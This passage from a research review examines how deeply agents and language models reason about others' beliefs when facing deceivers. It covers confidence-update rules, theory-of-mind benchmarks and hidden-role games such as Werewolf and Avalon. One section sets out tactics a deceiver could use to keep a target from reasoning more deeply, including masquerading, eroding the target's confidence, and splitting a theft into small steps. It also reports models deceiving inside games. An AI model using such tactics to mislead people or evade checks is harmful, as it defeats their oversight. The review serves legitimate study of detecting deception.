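where *d* is the probability that the opponent is a deceiver whom only deeper reasoning would reveal, *L* is the loss it would prevent, *c* is the cost of the extra computation, and *e* is the expected loss from misreading an honest opponent. With invented values of *L* = 5, *c* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the agent should go deeper if it thinks the chance of such a deceiver is above 20 percent. If the possible loss is 100, a chance of 1.2 percent is enough.

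The agent still has to estimate *d* from what it sees. De Weerd and colleagues' agents do something similar by tracking how well each depth predicts the opponent. An agent starts with zero confidence in every depth from DoM(0) up. After each move, it updates its confidence *c*ₖ in depth *k* according to its learning speed *λ*:

- If the prediction at depth *k* was wrong, *c*ₖ falls to (1 − *λ*) × *c*ₖ.
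- If it was right, but a shallower prediction was right too, *c*ₖ stays the same.
- If it was right and every shallower prediction was wrong, *c*ₖ rises to *λ* + (1 − *λ*) × *c*ₖ.

In one example, an agent with a learning speed of 0.6 has a confidence of 0.9 in DoM(0) and 0.1 in DoM(1). The opponent then plays paper, as both depths predicted. Confidence in DoM(0) rises to 0.96, but confidence in DoM(1) stays at 0.1 because DoM(0) was enough to explain the move. Favouring the simpler explanation makes the agent less likely to overestimate its opponent. It also lets a deep agent play like a shallow one when that works better, which the DoM(2) receiver in the ultimatum game cannot do.

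Other signals could play the same role, such as the Investigator's suspicion in Avalon, an anomaly alarm or a correction from the other party. In *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe a program that uses such corrections. It introduces students to others with similar interests, based on what they write about themselves. If it takes a student's birthplace for their current home and the student objects, a second layer of the program traces the error, corrects the record and explains the change. This updates the program's information about the student but doesn't change how many layers of belief it models.

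### How a deceiver could exploit the trigger

A deceiver that knows when its target will start to reason more deeply can try to avoid reaching that point. De Weerd and colleagues did not test their rule against such an opponent, but the rule's weak points can be inferred from how it works.

The most obvious weakness is the preference for simple explanations, which guards against over-mentalising but leaves the target open to a masquerade. Confidence in a deeper level rises only when every shallower prediction fails, so a deceiver can behave just as a shallow observer expects until the decisive move. Until then, the target's confidence in the deeper levels stays at zero, even if those levels would have predicted each move equally well.

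A deceiver could also make a target that has learned to reason more deeply lose confidence in that reasoning. Suppose the target's learning speed is 0.3 and its confidence in DoM(1) is 0.9. If the deceiver spends five rounds making moves that DoM(0) predicts correctly and DoM(1) does not, confidence in DoM(1) falls to 0.15. When the deceiver returns to its old behaviour, the target needs two rounds to bring its confidence in DoM(1) back above 0.5. That delay matters little in a long series of small bets, but it may be too long if one round is enough to do the damage.

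In the ultimatum game, failed predictions might not trigger anything, because any single offer could come from a random sender. An agent would need to look for another sign, such as a low total reward, which the anomaly detector checks for.

A trigger that relies on the opponent's own corrections is even easier to manipulate. A student has no reason to mislead a program about where they live, but a deceiver who had almost given himself away could "correct" the target's accurate suspicion. The target would then face the sceptical interrogator's problem of deciding whether to believe him.

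A deceiver may even want its target to mentalise more deeply. By behaving strangely in ways that don't matter, it could make the target waste computing time or suspect honest partners. An agent in the strict hierarchy is especially vulnerable because when it moves up a level, it loses the ability to recognise simple selfishness.

The size of a possible loss is harder to manipulate than a record of good behaviour, at least when the agent can calculate the loss itself. A buyer knows how much money is about to leave the account whether or not the seller has been honest so far. Under the rule above, a large enough loss justifies deeper reasoning even when the opponent has given almost no cause for suspicion. An agent could therefore reason shallowly about small exchanges and more deeply before any step it can't undo. A deceiver could respond by splitting a large theft into many small ones, so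 the agent would also need to track the total amount it had risked.

Checking at random times would make the trigger harder to anticipate. Suppose a deceiver gains 5 from a trick that succeeds and loses 5 from one that the target detects. If deeper reasoning always exposes the trick, the deceiver can expect no profit once the target reasons more deeply in at least half of their exchanges. Random checking works only if the deceiver loses something if caught and the target can reason deeply enough to recognise the trick.

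## Do language models use the depth that an adversary requires?

An agent that can adjust its depth of mentalising must still notice when an opponent requires greater depth. Most tests of theory of mind in language models provide little evidence of this ability, because they measure whether a model can answer a question about nested beliefs, such as "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" A model that answers correctly may still fail to act on such beliefs when it works with other agents, or fail to recognise, without being asked, that someone's beliefs matter. Failing to detect malicious intent is a failure of one of these two kinds, because nobody asks a deceiver's target the right question.

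### Naming the depth of a question

Wagner and colleagues tested whether models could name the order of belief that a question required. They drew 100 random questions from each of two benchmarks, HiToM and FANToM. HiToM has stories like the one about Sally and Anne, with questions from order 0 to 4, or DoM(−1) to DoM(3). FANToM has conversations that characters join and leave, with questions up to order 2, or DoM(1). The prompt explained how to count the levels, and the models gave a number either straight away or after writing out their reasoning.

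| Model | HiToM, number only | HiToM, with reasoning | FANToM, number only | FANToM, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 43% | 45% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 81% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 100% | 86% | 92% |

Models had done worse in earlier studies, which asked them to answer the questions themselves. On HiToM, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 31.5 percent correctly and GPT-4 answered 59 percent. On FANToM, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 10.1 percent correctly and GPT-4-turbo at most 49.7 percent. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are difficult because of the inference they require, not the choice of depth. The comparison is rough, because only GPT-3.5-turbo was tested on both tasks, and a depth is easier to guess correctly because there are only a few possible numbers.

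The models also scored exactly the same whether or not they saw the story. They could find the order by counting the beliefs in the question, so the test shows only that they could identify a depth that was explicit in the question.

Wagner and colleagues distinguish three types of error:

- Type A: the model reasons about minds when the task doesn't require it. They define this type only indirectly, by pointing out that a correct answer to such a task doesn't show that the model chose the right depth.
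- Type B: the model under-mentalises.
- Type C: the model chooses a suitable depth but reasons badly.

A question about what Anne thinks Sally thinks already specifies the depth of mentalising, so a wrong answer normally counts as a type C error. Type B errors can only appear if the model has to work out for itself that Sally's beliefs matter. A language model playing the receiver in the ultimatum game might answer well if asked what the sender wanted it to conclude from the opening offer, but during the game it has to think of that question itself.

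The two benchmarks also barely test whether models can spot deceit. In FANToM, whatever a character says counts as true. Some characters in HiToM lie, but the reader always learns the truth, and the prompt warns that characters may not be honest.

These results describe models from 2023 and 2024. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested models on their behaviour rather than with belief questions. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of its tasks, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others know.

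### Questions that look deeper than they are

A model may need less depth than the wording suggests even when it answers a belief question correctly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a model can pass the classic false-belief test with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shortcuts in questions with many layers of belief. One example is the question of where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where they saw it go.

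You and colleagues measure this with the *effective order* of a question. They split the question into shorter ones: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each, they find the latest event in the story that settles the answer. With *s*ⱼ as the event that settles the question about the first *j* people,

effective order = number of different events among *s*₁, …, *s*ₖ

Suppose Amy and Ben see a cake put in a cupboard, Ben leaves, and Amy sees it moved to the fridge. Where Amy thinks the cake is depends on the move, but where she thinks Ben thinks it is depends on what they saw together. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" therefore has an effective order of 2. If Ben had stayed, its effective order would have been 1.

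You and colleagues checked the deepest questions in three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Order according to the wording | Average effective order | Questions with the full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| HiToM | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only 3 of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions required fourth-order reasoning. In 85 percent of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a lower-order question or the object's real location. So when GPT-4o correctly labelled a HiToM question as fourth-order, it had identified the order of the question's wording, but answering the question seldom required reasoning at that order.

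You and colleagues then wrote 1,000 questions in which every layer depends on a different event, and tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on them. The table shows average accuracy. The first column covers all the questions, and the other two cover the half that uses stories rather than dialogues.

| Depth of the question | Direct answer | Written reasoning | With HopTrace |
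|---|---|---|---|
| DoM(0) | 73.5% | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| DoM(1) | 44.6% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| DoM(2) | 43.6% | 49.8% | 72.8% |
| DoM(3) | 20.0% | 39.3% | 70.3% |
| DoM(4) | 21.9% | 34.8% | 81.0% |

In HopTrace, You and colleagues' own method, the model only records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and an ordinary program works out the nested belief. When the program received correct records for a sample of 90 questions, it answered all of them correctly, compared with 73.1 percent when a model wrote the records. The models' main difficulty there was keeping track of who knew what.

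Extended thinking also raised the models' average accuracy without HopTrace, to 60.5 percent at DoM(3) and 57.9 percent at DoM(4). The models can therefore do better than their low scores for direct answers suggest. People found the questions hard too, answering 33.3 percent correctly in a small pilot, though they could not reread the stories.

At DoM(3), 75 percent of the errors by one smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, and half of those by another, Qwen3-32B, were correct answers to a shorter version of the question. You and colleagues blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time to see which one each answer depended on. These wrong answers usually depended on the paragraph that settled the shorter question. The models had slipped to a shallower depth than the question specified. By Wagner and colleagues' definitions, this is a type C error because the question fixed the depth, but the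 result looks just like under-mentalising.

### Acting on what others know

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares what models say about their partners with how they treat them. It places groups of agents, usually two or three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it is there, which requires seeing the bowl or hearing about it. A third may have to verify that the second knows. Measured by levels of nested knowledge, the tasks range from DoM(−1), where an agent only has to learn a fact, to DoM(1).

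The researchers rejected any task that agents failed even when every agent had all the private information, so that the remaining failures would not come from trouble moving around or handling objects. Seven models attempted each task three times, and after each attempt the agents answered questions about what the others knew. A program wrote the tasks from examples. Current models had failed 90 percent of the examples used for the "hard" set and 80 percent of those used for the "standard" set. The averages below are calculated from the seven models' scores.

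| Result | Standard set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that completed the task | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Attempts with correct answers about others' knowledge | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Tasks that the best model completed all three times | 22.5% | 0% |

On the hard set, models could often say what their partners knew but rarely used that knowledge. Gemini-Pro answered correctly in 63.3 percent of its attempts but completed the task in 6.7 percent. Juneja and colleagues present this as a general gap between reporting a belief and acting on it.

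The standard set does not show such a gap. Only two of the seven models, o3 and GPT-5.4-mini, answered better than they acted. Gemini-Flash completed 42.5 percent of its attempts but answered correctly in only 27.5 percent. Three models had missing runs, which counted as failures, but leaving them out gives 28 percent for acting and 27 percent for answering, so they don't explain the result. The models answered much better on the hard set, so its questions were probably easier, which would widen the gap there. The percentages are consistent with about 40 tasks in each set rather than the 150 the paper gives, so the scores of individual models are less precise than they seem.

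Depth explains little of the difficulty, since models were unreliable at every depth of mentalising that Juneja and colleagues tested. They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In seven cases, an agent passed on a crucial fact only after its partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did its job but never made sure that the teammate who needed to know had found out. An agent could make these mistakes through poor planning or bookkeeping as well as through shallow mentalising.

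None of the agents is an adversary. In half of the tasks they have private goals, but these don't directly conflict with the shared one. Some agents announced their private goals immediately, which let their partners block them. A real adversary could exploit this habit even in a model that answers every belief question correctly.

### Finding a hidden enemy

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Avalon do include an enemy. A few players secretly work against the rest, who have to identify them.

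Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, studied such a game before language models commonly played them. Their agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error. Four blue players try to rescue a general, a red player tries to kill him, and a green player cuts wood. Blue players cannot see which team anyone else is on. Some of the red players earned a bonus for misleading others:

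bonus = −log(*ρ*), where *ρ* = observer's belief in red's true role after the action / belief before it

The bonus is positive when the action makes the observer less likely to believe the truth. The red player estimates the bonus by predicting what others will conclude about the red player, which requires DoM(1).

Against red players trained with this bonus, blue players gave the true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 against ordinary red players. A blue player that ignored its observations and used only the number of players on each team would average 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that watching deceivers left the blue players worse informed than not watching at all. They may be right, but the margin of error on the 0.617 is 0.08, so the true value could be above 0.659. The red players' average score also rose only from −8.71 to −7.21 with the bonus, where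 −10 is a defeat. The study did not vary how deeply the blue players reasoned.

Language models seem to deceive more easily than they detect deception in such games. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports that in a Werewolf test called WOLF, the werewolves made deceptive statements on 31 percent of their turns, while the other players judged statements with about 52 percent accuracy. The test counted a statement as deceptive if the speaker labelled it so, which is a weak standard. These figures don't show whether the listeners reasoned too shallowly or had too little evidence.

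#### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, players can do well by voting out whoever looks most suspicious, without considering anyone's reasons. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) changes this by adding a Jester, who wins only if the others vote them out and therefore tries to look guilty. If the Jester wins, everyone else loses. The other nine players are two werewolves, six villagers and a doctor who sides with the villagers.

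When GPT-4.1 played every role, the villagers won all 11 games without a Jester and 35 percent of games with one. Mittal takes the drop as a direct measure of failed theory of mind, since the model and the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

The villagers may have lacked evidence. A language model that read the finished games identified the Jester in 25.1 percent of its guesses, about the rate expected from picking one of the four roles at random. Suppose the villagers could tell that the Jester and the two werewolves were suspicious, but could not tell the three apart. If they voted them out in random order and nobody died at night, they would remove both werewolves before the Jester in one game out of three. That is close to the 35 percent of games they won, so deeper reasoning might not have helped them much.

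The werewolves' mistakes are better evidence because each werewolf knows who the other one is, so a third player who looks just as guilty is probably the Jester. The instructions also warned against voting someone out merely for looking suspicious. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 werewolves still voted for the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 percent of games, which contributed to their own defeat. DeepSeek-V3.1 werewolves did so in 20 to 30 percent of games, and Llama-3.3-70B werewolves in 30 to 40 percent.

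Even these votes have other possible explanations. A werewolf that protects a suspicious player may draw suspicion to itself, and a model may tend to go along with a majority. Each of the main conditions had only 10 games, and all three models are now old.

Mittal changed the game's incentives but did not set or measure how deeply the voters reasoned. A villager could reason at DoM(2) about how the Jester expects the group to react, or could just add "acts guilty on purpose" to its list of behaviours, like the "disguised greedy" type in the ultimatum game. Mittal measured depth only for the Jesters, which in some games kept notes on what had worked. DeepSeek's Jester distinguished between looking like a werewolf and looking like a villager in 15.4 percent of its notes, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-4.1's and none for Llama's. DeepSeek's Jester also improved the most, from 3 wins in 10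 games to 7. Mittal calls such notes third-order, but they compare two impressions and don't necessarily add another layer of belief.

#### More time to think

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had copies of GPT-5.1 play 188 games of Avalon. In 18 of them, the players' thinking time was varied between low, medium and high, which averaged 7.5, 37.5 and 107 seconds per decision. Evil players can sabotage a mission at once or let the early ones succeed to gain trust. They waited in 9 of the 12 games with medium or high thinking time and in none of the 6 with low thinking time. But they also waited in 27 of 76 other five-player games with low thinking time.

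A deceiver who waits is masquerading, because for a while it acts just as a loyal player would. The variable that Ellawela calls "reasoning depth" was the time available for thinking, which a model can use for anything. The result suggests that extra computation can help a deceiver, but it doesn't show that the model represented more layers of belief, or that loyal players would benefit as much from extra computation.

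The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that making models larger or improving their reasoning in the usual ways does not reliably improve their strategic behaviour. So although extended thinking raised scores on the questions from You and colleagues, it may not protect a model that is playing against an adversary.

Detecting deception can also depend on memory. *Confident at the moment of action* describes a study in which models playing a long series of poker hands began to model their opponents only when they had a lasting memory. Without one, a model could miss a pattern of deception however deeply it reasoned about each hand. But memory can also help the deceiver. In Ellawela's games, agents remembered earlier games, and those with good reputations got 46 percent more places on teams, although roles changed at random each game.

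### Testing whether a model notices by itself

The language models in these hidden-role games are told in the rules that enemies exist and what those enemies want. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) uses this in Avalon by having a separate probabilistic program track each player's likely role. Hidden-role games can therefore test whether a model acts well once it expects deception, but not whether it would come to expect deception without being told.

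The ultimatum game gives the receiver no such warning, so researchers could adapt it to test this. A language model would play the receiver against the disguised sender, a truly random one and a plainly greedy one. In some games it would be given only the rules. In others, it would also have to state before each response what the sender might want it to believe. If the model accepted the disguised sender's low offers only when it didn't have to state this, it could reason deeply enough but had not detected the need to, which is a type B error. If it was deceived in both conditions, it may have reasoned badly or been unable to reason at the required depth. Refusing the random sender's offers because of an imagined trick would be over-mentalising.

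A few precautions would help rule out other causes. The model should see a list of all previous offers, so that forgetting cannot explain the result. The experimenters should vary the wording of the question, in case it works merely as a hint to be suspicious. They should also ask some of the models afterwards to assess the sender, because developers train models to be agreeable, and a model that has recognised the trick might accept a bad offer anyway.

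Wagner and colleagues call for similar tests, in which the model takes part in the interaction, must decide whether to mentalise, and meets partners who mentalise at different depths.
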